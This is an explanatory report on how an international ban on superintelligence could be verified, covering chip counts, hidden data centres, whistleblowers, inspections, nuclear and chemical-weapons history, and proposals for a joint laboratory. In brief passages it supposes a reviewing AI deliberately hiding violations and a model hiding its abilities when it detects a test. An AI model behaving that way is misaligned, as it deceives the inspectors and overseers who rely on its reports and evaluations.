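**Limits on networking.** With existing equipment, inspectors could allow fast links within small groups of chips, which large models need in order to run, but only slow links between groups. This would hinder ordinary training, in which chips keep exchanging corrections to the weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, that is about 200 gigabytes at each step, which would take 64 seconds over a link of 25 gigabits a second. Over a hundred thousand steps, communication alone would take 74 days. Slow links would matter much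 less for a chatbot's answers, which are only a few kilobytes of text each.

Scher and colleagues warn that this depends on the algorithms of 2025. Developers are finding ways to train models with less communication between chips, which is also why the treaty has to count small clusters. Much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to running the model, so parts of it look like permitted use.

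**Mechanisms built into chips.** A chip could report what it was doing, or stop working unless inspectors renewed its permission. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist a capable state afraid of being caught, though weaker versions might be ready in months. They saw little progress in the following year. Installing the mechanisms would take more time, perhaps one or two years for existing chips if governments already knew where the chips were.

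The proposed Chip Security Act in the United States would require tracking technology in chips. That would help combat smuggling, but a chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. A mechanism that could resist a government with years to take the chip apart is still speculative.

None of these methods is good at detecting illegal research done with a legal model. Inspectors would have to spot it among billions of ordinary conversations. AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but nobody knows how much they miss.

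Counting H100-equivalents also understates how much of this work new chips can do. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch estimates that one Nvidia GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200 for running AI agents, while its advantage in arithmetic speed is much smaller. In a test with one real AI model, the GB300 achieved about half of what Epoch had calculated, but the world's capacity to run agents is still growing much faster than the number of H100-equivalents.

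If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the MIRI draft would require the owner to switch them off.

### How many chips could go missing?

If inspectors missed 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.2% of a stock of 50 million, these chips would perform 4.9 × 10^19 operations a second at half their rated speed (100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.5). They would reach 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI ceiling, in under six hours, and 10^26, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, in about 23 days.

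| Share of stock missing | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 750,000 | 45 minutes | 3 days |
| 0.2% | 100,000 | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 0.013% | 6,400 | 4 days | 1 year |
| 0.00013% | 64 | 1 year | 100 years |

The top row uses Scott Alexander's estimate of the share of chips that would escape inspectors under the AI Futures Project's plan. To stop a covert project from reaching even 10^26 operations within a year, inspectors could miss only about one chip in 8,000. To stop it from reaching 10^24, they could miss only about one in 800,000, and no count could be that accurate.

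The missing chips would be dangerous only if somebody brought them together or linked them well enough to work on one job. A single site with 100,000 H100s would need more than 100 megawatts of electricity, so it would be much easier to find than the same chips in a thousand warehouses. Building ASI also takes many experiments and skilled staff, not just one large training run. This is why the AI Futures Project estimates that even the project in the top row would need more than a decade.

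Counting chips can therefore keep a covert project much smaller than today's leading companies, but it can't enforce the treaty's ceiling on every hidden chip. To do that, governments would also have to find hidden sites and slow down research.

Slower research would make an incomplete count less dangerous over time. If research continued at a tenth of its former effort, the computation needed for a given job would fall by about 10% a year. If 10% of the hidden chips (an invented figure) also failed each year and the owners could not replace them, the covert project would not become more capable. With research at full speed, the same shrinking stock could do 2.7 times as much each year as the year before.

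Waiting makes the count harder. If the stock grows 2.6-fold again in the next year, 100,000 chips will be less than 0.1% of it.

### What the checks would cost

Inspectors would work near very valuable secrets. A leading company's data centre may contain its model weights, training methods and customers' files, and a military one may contain intelligence or weapons research. Scher and colleagues suggest that sensitive sites have more automatic monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. The draft also forbids inspectors of training runs from taking away data or storage devices. But an inspector can still remember a useful idea, such as a training method, which may be valuable even without the code.

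The register would also be sensitive, since rival governments could use it to locate and destroy a country's AI industry. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk in the START I treaty, exchanging the coordinates of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement.

Ordinary data centres would have more paperwork and less freedom to change their equipment. Operators would have to wait two weeks before moving a rack of AI chips to another building, and would have to store broken chips until inspectors could watch their destruction. Under the draft, owners should also avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers, because a mixture is harder to monitor. Many companies now keep both in the same place, and Scher and colleagues concede that separating them may not be worth the trouble.

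The largest cost might come at the start, from switching off chips that inspectors were not yet ready to check. If this affected a tenth of the stock, 5 million H100-equivalents would sit idle. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, they would be worth roughly $150 billion, though newer chips cost less for the same speed. Governments could reduce the loss by training inspectors and testing the monitoring equipment before a treaty took effect.

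## Finding secret projects

Inspectors can watch the chips in a declared data centre, but a cheat would not declare one. Scher considers three kinds of violator, who would leave different traces:

- A state might run a covert project, like a new Manhattan Project for ASI. It would have money, guards and perhaps a hidden data centre. Outsiders might notice its electricity use, its purchases or the researchers who had left their old jobs, but only if they knew where to look.
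- A known company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, might do forbidden research alongside legal work such as running its existing chatbots. Inspectors would know its staff and buildings and could demand its code and records.
- Rogue academics might carry on out of conviction, with a few chips. They would leave almost no physical trace, though some might publish their results or try to recruit others. Scher expects them to progress slowly unless they find a new way of building AI.

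Scher lists 28 things that governments could do about them, some of which would only prevent violations, not detect them:

| Aim | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Find covert projects | Whistleblowers; spying on known high-risk targets; searching for unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants and inspections; orders from leaders to comply; lie detectors; sting operations |
| Watch known companies and researchers | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring software on work computers; checks on chip-design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from employees; advance review of research plans; review before publication; training for researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in AI ability; secure workplaces |
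| Check what declared chips are doing | Review of training methods; review of training data; scanning what people ask AI models to do; looking for forbidden experiments; letting chips run only approved models |
| Stop dangerous tools from spreading | Not developing AI that can do AI research; guarding any that exists; guarding algorithms and data |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be best at finding covert projects, and automated checks would be best for monitoring known companies. The hardest problem on the list is finding a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

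### Hidden data centres

AI research can need very little equipment. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that fewer than eight H100s were enough for about half of them. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight older chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways to do the same calculations and could be tested without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed many chips at once, such as a method of spreading a model across a cluster that took the computing speed of about 50 H100s.

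Barnett counted only the experiments in the original papers, so the figures leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. But researchers short of chips would waste fewer of them. The computing speed used for a new innovation has been growing about 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s by 2028. If researchers need that much, a covert project will become easier to find, but they may just be using what they have.

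Eight H100s draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size. Under the MIRI draft, governments would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so that people cannot easily build a cluster from loose chips. Scher and colleagues rely on whistleblowers to report some of the clusters that go undetected. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that agreements between states that distrust each other will become impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns.

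Larger sites, like the one at Horinger, are easier to see on satellite images, and infrared images can show their waste heat. But a cluster of 6,400 H100s, enough to do 10^26 operations in a year, would draw only about 9 megawatts, so a government could hide it inside a factory that already used that much power.

A government could also put the chips underground or underwater. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that few companies have built an underwater data centre, so the government would probably have to hire one of them and trust its staff. Inspectors could also ask the makers of cooling and power equipment where their products went. Splitting the chips among many small sites would hide them from satellites, but more people would have to know about them.

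### Would somebody talk?

Frontier models have taken hundreds of people to build. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Suppose each person who knows about a covert project independently has a 0.2% chance of exposing it each year. The chance that *n* people all stay silent for *t* years is then 0.998^(*n* × *t*).

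| People who know | Silent for 1 year | Silent for 3 years | Silent for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 94% | 82% |
| 100 | 82% | 55% | 14% |
| 287 | 56% | 18% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 0.2% | Almost zero |

The 0.2% figure is invented, but the table shows why a small team is much safer for anyone breaking the ban. A hundred people are as likely to keep a secret for ten years as a thousand people are to keep it for one year.

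Governments can try to raise the 0.2% by protecting and paying people who come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that money played some part in 27% of their cases, although rewards were rarely available, and that at least 87% of the whistleblowers had moral reasons.

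Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers, and four of the 30 received death threats. Someone who exposed a state's secret weapons project would probably face worse. There would also be no fine from which to pay the whistleblower a share, so other governments would have to promise a fixed sum. Scher suggests offering asylum to the whistleblower's family as well, since a government could otherwise punish relatives who stayed behind.

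At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But half reported it inside their own organisation first, which would be useless if its leaders had ordered the forbidden research. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end, it typically lasted about three years, and in a quarter of those cases it lasted eight years or more. Beri and Baker could only study wrongdoing that came to light, so the true durations are probably longer. Even three years could be too long, since a covert project with 6,400 H100s could complete three training runs of 10^26 operations in that time.

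At known sites, inspectors could confidentially show employees what their employer had declared, so that the employees could spot a lie. Inspectors could also meet employees regularly in person, because a government that controlled the phones and the internet could block other ways of reporting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* highlights whistleblower programmes and interviews as human sources that can build confidence in an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that governments could use both at short notice, because neither needs complex new technology.

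Interviews can expose a secret project even when its staff try to hide it, because people who have agreed to lie may contradict one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not established that polygraph tests are reliable for screening, although the CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take them.

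Article IX of the MIRI draft, in the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, would also let inspectors track the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov used a similar clue in 1942, when he noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Under an AI ban, everyone in the field would stop publishing, so inspectors would have to look for experts without a convincing new job. Most of these people would turn out to have retired, fallen ill or wanted to be left alone, and all of them would have lost some privacy.

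### Intelligence agencies

Spies can intercept messages, recruit insiders and look for payments to hire researchers or rent chips, all without a suspect's cooperation. Police could also run sting operations, for example by pretending to recruit for a covert project and seeing who applied. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed each side to watch the other with satellites and other "national technical means", and forbade both sides from interfering with these.

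An international enforcement body would depend heavily on national intelligence agencies, which have often told the IAEA about violations it had not discovered itself. Governments are unlikely to create an international body with its own spies, because it could expose every member's secrets. In practice, the United States and China would watch each other, and most other countries would have to trust what one of the two told them.

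Spies have less to look for in a secret AI project than in a nuclear weapons programme. A nuclear programme needs uranium and large plants to enrich it, or reactors to make plutonium. AI research has little physical presence apart from chips and data centres, and a small project needs few of them.

### Watching known companies

Inspectors could put full-time auditors inside companies that used to build frontier models, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. A few auditors could not read everything that thousands of programmers wrote, so Scher suggests using AI to review all the code, experiment logs and research documents. The AI would flag only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm, so foreign inspectors would not see the company's other secrets.

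Companies already use AI to find bugs in code, so part of this technology exists. It would be harder to prove to a suspicious foreign government that a company had submitted all its code and had not fooled the reviewing AI. The reviewing AI might also be misaligned and deliberately hide violations. A researcher could also do forbidden work on a private laptop, unless the company made its staff work in secure rooms without their own devices.

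Some cheaper checks could start at once. At least five employees from different departments could regularly sign a statement that they know of no forbidden research, much as American executives must personally certify their companies' accounts. A determined cheat could find five people willing to lie, but each would risk prosecution.

Inspectors could also test a company's models for unexplained improvement, which would suggest that someone had broken either the computing limits or the research ban. This only works on models they can access, and a model that detects a test may hide what it can do. Reviewing the methods used in large training runs would be more useful, because a covert project may want to try its discoveries on a bigger, legal cluster. Inspectors could then block those runs even if they never found where the research took place.

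### Inspections at short notice

If a whistleblower names a building, inspectors have to get inside before the owners can clear it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member state, which cannot refuse. No member has done so since the treaty took effect in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) still reports to its members on whether it is ready for one, most recently in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

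Syria was the obvious case for a challenge inspection. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, which inspectors thought they had eliminated by 2016. According to the research institute SIPRI, later investigations proved that Syria had broken the treaty and used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Even after a gas attack on Douma killed about 43 people in 2018, Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, still described such a request as uncharted territory.

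Inspectors worked in Syria for over a decade without learning the full extent of its chemical weapons programme. They got much better access only after Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, and have since found undeclared chemical weapons, as Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* reports. OPCW (2026) says that more than 100 places may have been involved in the programme. Its staff had visited 20 of them since March 2025, and the new authorities had handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents.

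Governments may avoid requesting challenge inspections because a request is a public accusation, and a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and makes the suspect look innocent. An AI treaty could make requests less insulting by giving each side a yearly quota of inspections to use without explanation. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, though only at declared bases.

The inspections would also have to be faster than those under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a host keep inspectors outside the gates for up to four and a half days after they land. Nerve agents can leave traces for years, but someone could delete a model's weights and all the research notes in an afternoon. Removing thousands of chips and their cooling equipment would be harder, because inspectors could watch the exits while they waited. They might therefore prove that an illegal data centre existed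 without learning what it had been used for.

### When AI does the research

Most of these methods look for people, so they would work less well if AI replaced researchers, and AI already does some of the research at leading companies. If a covert project replaced 900 of its 1,000 staff with AI, the chance that everyone stayed silent for a year would rise from 14% to 82%. The project might still need managers, technicians and builders, but tracking the few thousand people who know how to build frontier models would no longer help much. Scher writes that a project now needs both experts and computing power, but will need only computing power once AI is good enough at research.

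A secret project would have to run its AI researchers on hidden chips, which would increase its electricity use. But inspectors could find this hard to detect, because running a model takes relatively few chips and small models can run on home computers.

AI also makes legal sites easier to police. Where AIs do the research, inspectors could read everything they wrote. Inspectors could also use AI auditors, and erase an auditor's memory after it had seen a company's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests training AIs that work as engineers to refuse forbidden work and report anyone who asks for it. A cheat could undo this training, but the people who did so would be potential witnesses.

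None of this would help if a state ran stolen or published model weights on unmonitored chips. AI research therefore makes known companies easier to watch, but it makes covert projects, which are the greater danger, much harder to find.

The best remedy would have been to start the ban before AI could do this research. Scher suggests that the rules might limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data and require the model to score below a set threshold on tests of AI research. Those rules wouldn't affect existing models, and company security is unlikely to keep a determined state from stealing their weights.

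### False alarms

Suppose 10 of 200 suspected states (5%) are cheating on the ban. Intelligence agencies have an indicator, such as unexplained electricity use near a military base, that appears in 60% of cheating states and 3% of innocent ones. It would flag 6 of the cheating states and about 6 of the 190 innocent ones (190 × 0.03 = 5.7). Only about half of the flagged states would be cheating, even though the indicator is 20 times more likely to appear in a cheating state than in an innocent one. It would also miss four of the cheating states.

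A second indicator, equally good and independent of the first, would let governments choose which mistake to reduce:

| Rule for raising the alarm | Cheats caught, out of 10 | Innocent states accused, out of 190 | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 6 | 5.7 | 51% |
| Either of two indicators | 8.4 | 11.2 | 43% |
| Both indicators | 3.6 | 0.2 | 95% |

If governments wait for both signs before accusing a state, they will rarely accuse an innocent one but will miss most of the cheats. Governments have made both mistakes with weapons programmes, missing one that was real and accusing a state of running another that did not exist.

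### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons completely, took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, and it was secretly expanding its own biological weapons programme at the time. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian research organisation and employed about 30,000 people at its height, according to one of its former leaders.

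Western agencies did see signs of the Soviet biological weapons program. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A member could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

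The first senior scientist to defect, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in October 1989. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991 and left convinced that the programme was illegal, although their hosts had cleaned up the sites beforehand. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed.

This is a bad result for anyone relying on whistleblowers. If 30,000 people worked on the programme for the 14 years from 1975 to 1989, and only one revealed it, each person's chance of doing so was about 0.0002% a year (1 in 420,000), roughly 800 times lower than the figure in the table above. That estimate is too low, because many of the staff did not know what their work was for. If only 1,000 people understood it, the chance for each of them was about 0.007% a year, and a project with that many informed staff would have a 93% chance of staying secret for one year and about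 a 50% chance of staying secret for ten.

A modern AI project might leak more, since researchers have friends abroad and are used to changing employers, or less, since it could be far smaller. Either way, a government should not conclude that a rival is innocent just because nobody has come forward.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. Searchers found some old shells but no stockpiles, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed nearly all of its weapons in 1991.

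The agencies had reason to suspect Iraq, which had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991 and a biological one until 1995, and had obstructed inspectors for years. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that Iraq was cheating, instead of 5%, would be 95% sure after one alarm from the indicator described above. The agencies started from a belief that had once been correct, so weak evidence seemed to confirm it.

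They also treated connected pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Much of the case for mobile germ-weapon laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying. His claims appeared in many reports, but repeating them added no evidence. The CIA thought some aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, but experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were probably for ordinary rockets.

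Many AI sites would be similarly hard to judge. A guarded building full of chips might be used to train a forbidden model, break codes or simulate nuclear explosions, and a government might refuse to let anyone in even if the work was legal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which would remove one legitimate reason for refusing.

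The Soviet Union escaped because nobody had a way to check a reasonable suspicion. Inspections were possible in Iraq, and they worked. UN inspectors made more than 700 visits between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no sign of active programmes, but American leaders took this as evidence that Iraq was good at hiding them. Under an AI ban, either of two weak indicators should be enough to send inspectors, since this would mean about 11 needless inspections for every 8 cheats found. Governments should need independent evidence before doing anything more drastic, and they would have to agree in advance what an inspection must find, or fail to find, to clear a suspect.

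## Setting up one international laboratory for the forbidden work

Most of the proposals would lift the ban once researchers know how to align ASI. Inspections can maintain the ban until then, but learning how to align ASI takes research, some of which may involve the systems the ban forbids. A joint laboratory would be the only place where that research was allowed.

### Does a ban need a laboratory?

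In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thought nobody could prove that superintelligence was safe without first building it. According to Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*, he argued that the ban would therefore need a "sanctioned venue and institution" where it could be built. Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", because a group of governments, which already control armies and police, would have sole control of the most powerful technology ever made.

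Ball treats the laboratory as a reason to reject the ban. Mowshowitz quotes him in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* as saying he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence.

Max Tegmark, who runs the institute, debated Ball afterwards. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball debate ban superintelligence*, Tegmark points out that makers of drugs and aircraft must satisfy independent scientists that a product is safe enough before they can sell it. Governments can demand this evidence without making the drugs themselves, so a ban does not have to end in a government monopoly. But drug companies get much of their evidence by trying a drug on a few volunteers, which nobody can do with an ASI. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk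 to an acceptable level.

Researchers could gather some of the evidence from theory and existing models, without a laboratory. A laboratory would also let them experiment on more capable models. These experiments would be most useful, and also most dangerous, if important faults appear only in those models.

### The MAGIC consortium

The best-known design for such a laboratory is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues propose making it the only organisation in the world allowed to train a model with more than about 10^24 FLOP. Member governments would order cloud companies to block larger training runs everywhere else, and would lower the limit as algorithms improved. National regulators would have to closely monitor runs above a second, lower limit.

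The consortium would look for safer designs before it looked for more capable ones:

1. It would start with models about as capable as the largest existing ones, and change their design so that people could understand how they worked and predict what they could not do.
2. It would try to prove that these models were safe.
3. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable. If it failed, it would stop building and wait for new evidence.

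The designs that Hausenloy and colleagues mention include "cognitive emulations", which would imitate human reasoning closely enough to have predictable limits, and systems that keep their model of the world separate from the part that plans and acts. They admit there is little evidence yet that safer designs work. They also expect such designs to be less capable than ordinary models trained with the same resources. Their main argument for a monopoly is that a company that adopted these designs would therefore lose customers to one that didn't.

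The rule that the laboratory starts with the largest existing models needs updating. In 2023 those models were at the level of GPT-4. Today's already do part of the work of AI research, so the laboratory's first experiments would be much riskier than its designers had in mind. A treaty could avoid this by specifying the level of capability at which the laboratory starts.

Even research aimed at safety could make AI more dangerous. Suppose the laboratory found a way to make a small model as capable as a much larger one, so that researchers could understand it more easily. Anyone who applied the method to a large model might make it far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want the consortium to vet its findings before sharing them with other researchers, including those in member countries.

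The first products would probably be scientific. Specialised AI might find new medicines, for example, and the consortium could give the results to every member at almost no extra cost. General-purpose systems would come later, if the consortium judged them safe enough, and members would share the profits.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site such as Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with both the United States and China. Because a single team might miss good ideas, they also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own research, though this would be harder to guard.

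They acknowledge that they do not address whether any of this is politically feasible. They say only that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans, which might grow into a treaty.

### Other designs

*A Narrow Path* proposes a similar laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), but leaves the science of powerful AI to the plan's last phase, after the national laws and international institutions are in place. One reader commented that companies might accept GUARD more readily if it could sell shares in itself and subscriptions to its models. But shareholders would want better models every year, which would bring back much of the commercial pressure that the ban was supposed to remove.

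Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a public-private project led by the United States and its allies. It would begin with a pilot, grow as the pilot produced results, absorb the remaining projects in those countries, and finally make agreements with adversaries.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized countries build frontier models together so that they don't have to depend on American or Chinese ones. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The paper does not propose a ban, so its laboratory would be one more competitor. The laboratory would be illegal under a worldwide limit of 10^24 FLOP.

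Still, the blueprint gives some idea of what a frontier laboratory costs. It extends past trends to project that the largest training run in 2028 will cost about $6.6 billion and the largest cluster about $20.6 billion. If forty countries split the cost of that cluster, each would pay about $500 million. A laboratory with a monopoly might spend far less, because it would have no competitors to keep up with and the ban would leave many chips idle.

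*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* (2026) proposes the most elaborate design, an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). Besides training new models, it would control most of the world's frontier computing and monitor how people used it. The design is based on the European Coal and Steel Community, which in 1952 put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a joint authority, partly to make another war between them harder.

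The three designs below differ on most of the choices that founders would have to make.

| Choice | MAGIC | Oxford blueprint | IOCCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a monopoly? | Yes, above 10^24 FLOP | No | Yes, above a limit that falls as algorithms improve |
| Who joins? | Any state, but fewer take part in the most sensitive research | Mid-sized AI powers | Any state, perhaps with European countries first |
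| What may it build? | Safer versions of existing models, then more capable ones | Models at or near the frontier | Safe advanced AI, and defences against its misuse |
| Who can stop it? | Its own leaders, if they cannot prove safety | Its appointed leaders, overseen by members | A large enough minority of members |
| Who receives the results? | All members | Members, probably under licence | All members, for approved and monitored uses |

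### Monopoly, membership and the power to stop

A monopoly removes the pressure to hurry, but it also concentrates the research on whatever approach its leaders prefer. If they choose badly, nobody else can try something better. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety. The laboratory could keep two or three teams working separately and have each look for faults in the others' models, as long as it didn't reward the team that built the most capable model.

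The members would have to include the United States and China, which together have most of the world's AI chips. Belfield's plan to start with allies would be easier to begin, because they already share secrets and intelligence. But in the early years China would see its rivals pooling their chips and researchers, and might reasonably conclude that they were trying to win the AI race. That would give it a strong reason to speed up its own work before anyone offered it a deal.

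The founders also have to decide where the laboratory must stop. They could confine it to redesigning models at today's level of capability, let it build models as capable as the best human experts, or let it build ASI once it met some standard of safety. MAGIC's standard is proof of safety. If the members took that literally, and Mowshowitz is right that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, the laboratory would never build one. A weaker standard would require them to agree on how much risk to accept, and they would be wise to do that before the staff had a promising model and a reason to argue for accepting more.

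Somebody other than the laboratory's staff should be able to stop its work. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes letting a minority of member states impose a pause on AI progress against the organisation's wishes. A minority, suggested at around 30% but possibly higher, could also switch off computing equipment remotely. At 30%, that would take 18 states in an organisation of 60. As a last resort, a single state could destroy the data centres, which the organisation would build in remote places for this reason.

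With a low threshold, 18 states might threaten a shutdown to get a larger share of the benefits. That still looks better than requiring a majority, because losing time to an unnecessary pause is much less serious than the catastrophe that could follow if a pause came too late. But a vote helps only if the members know that something is wrong, and most of their information would come from the laboratory's own scientists. The enforcement body that inspects everyone else should therefore inspect the laboratory too, with staff who can read its code.

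When sharing its results, the laboratory would have to separate products from methods. A new drug is safe to give to every member, but the model that designed it may not be. A state that joined to gain access to powerful AI might be disappointed to receive only medicines, so the founders would need to agree at the start on what members would receive.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments have seriously discussed an international monopoly on a dangerous technology once before. In December 1945, four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Soviet Union agreed to an American and British proposal for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, had to decide what to offer.

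Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired a committee on the subject. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, did most of the work, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist. The resulting Acheson–Lilienthal report came out in March 1946.

The consultants thought inspections alone would fail because inspectors would have to guess the intentions of every country that ran its own uranium mines and plants. The consultants instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and take over all the dangerous work, including research on bombs. Any mine or plant outside the authority would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The compute limits in the AI proposals use the same idea. A large training run outside the laboratory would be illegal even if it was meant to help cure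 cancer.

The report also gives a reason, mostly missing from the AI proposals, for having a laboratory. The consultants wanted the authority to be in "the very forefront of technical competence", because an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

They also considered what would happen if the arrangement broke down. The authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil. Countries could keep civilian power stations, which would run on fuel "denatured" by mixing in another form of the same element to make it useless for bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that critics almost immediately, and rightly, attacked this as impractical.

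President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for other people's report and made several changes:

- No country could use its veto in the Security Council to protect itself from punishment for atomic violations.
- Punishment would be "immediate, swift, and sure", and might include an atomic attack.
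- The first step would be a survey of raw materials, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working.
- Private companies would do much of the mining and refining.

Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out the controls. Breaking the ban would be a crime against humanity, each state would set its own penalties, and the veto would stay. The MIRI draft has similar ideas about criminal law, though it relies far more on inspection.

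In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. The commission stopped its work in 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, but it has no monopoly on nuclear work.

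### Why the plan failed

One problem with Baruch's plan was the order of the concessions. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of how far its scientists had got and of how much uranium it had. The plan asked the Soviet Union to reveal both at the start, and the United States could then have withdrawn and kept its bombs.

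Inspection was another problem. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection system could have revealed enough for the Americans to rule out a secret Soviet bomb without Stalin seeing it as a threat to the Soviet Union's survival.

The two governments didn't much want an agreement either. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after Hiroshima, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years, partly because they believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. By the middle of 1946 both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

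Baruch's attack on the veto made matters worse for little gain. If a great power broke the agreement, the others could go to war whether or not the Security Council approved, so the veto hardly mattered in practice. But Baruch had told the American public that removing it was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. It would have needed very different circumstances, such as two equally strong superpowers or a new Soviet leader in 1945.

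### What the Baruch Plan suggests about AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss the Baruch Plan treat it as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues, for example, argue that rivals will consider a plan unfair if it locks in one country's lead. They contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would make them safer. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly may be far less feasible than partial controls aimed at particular dangers.

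The history also gives some reason for hope. Before 1945 hardly anyone in government would have considered handing a country's best weapon to an international body, and within a year it was official American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe think that a frightening new technology and a sense of crisis can make radical proposals respectable for a short time. A government that wanted a joint laboratory might therefore benefit from having a text ready before the crisis.

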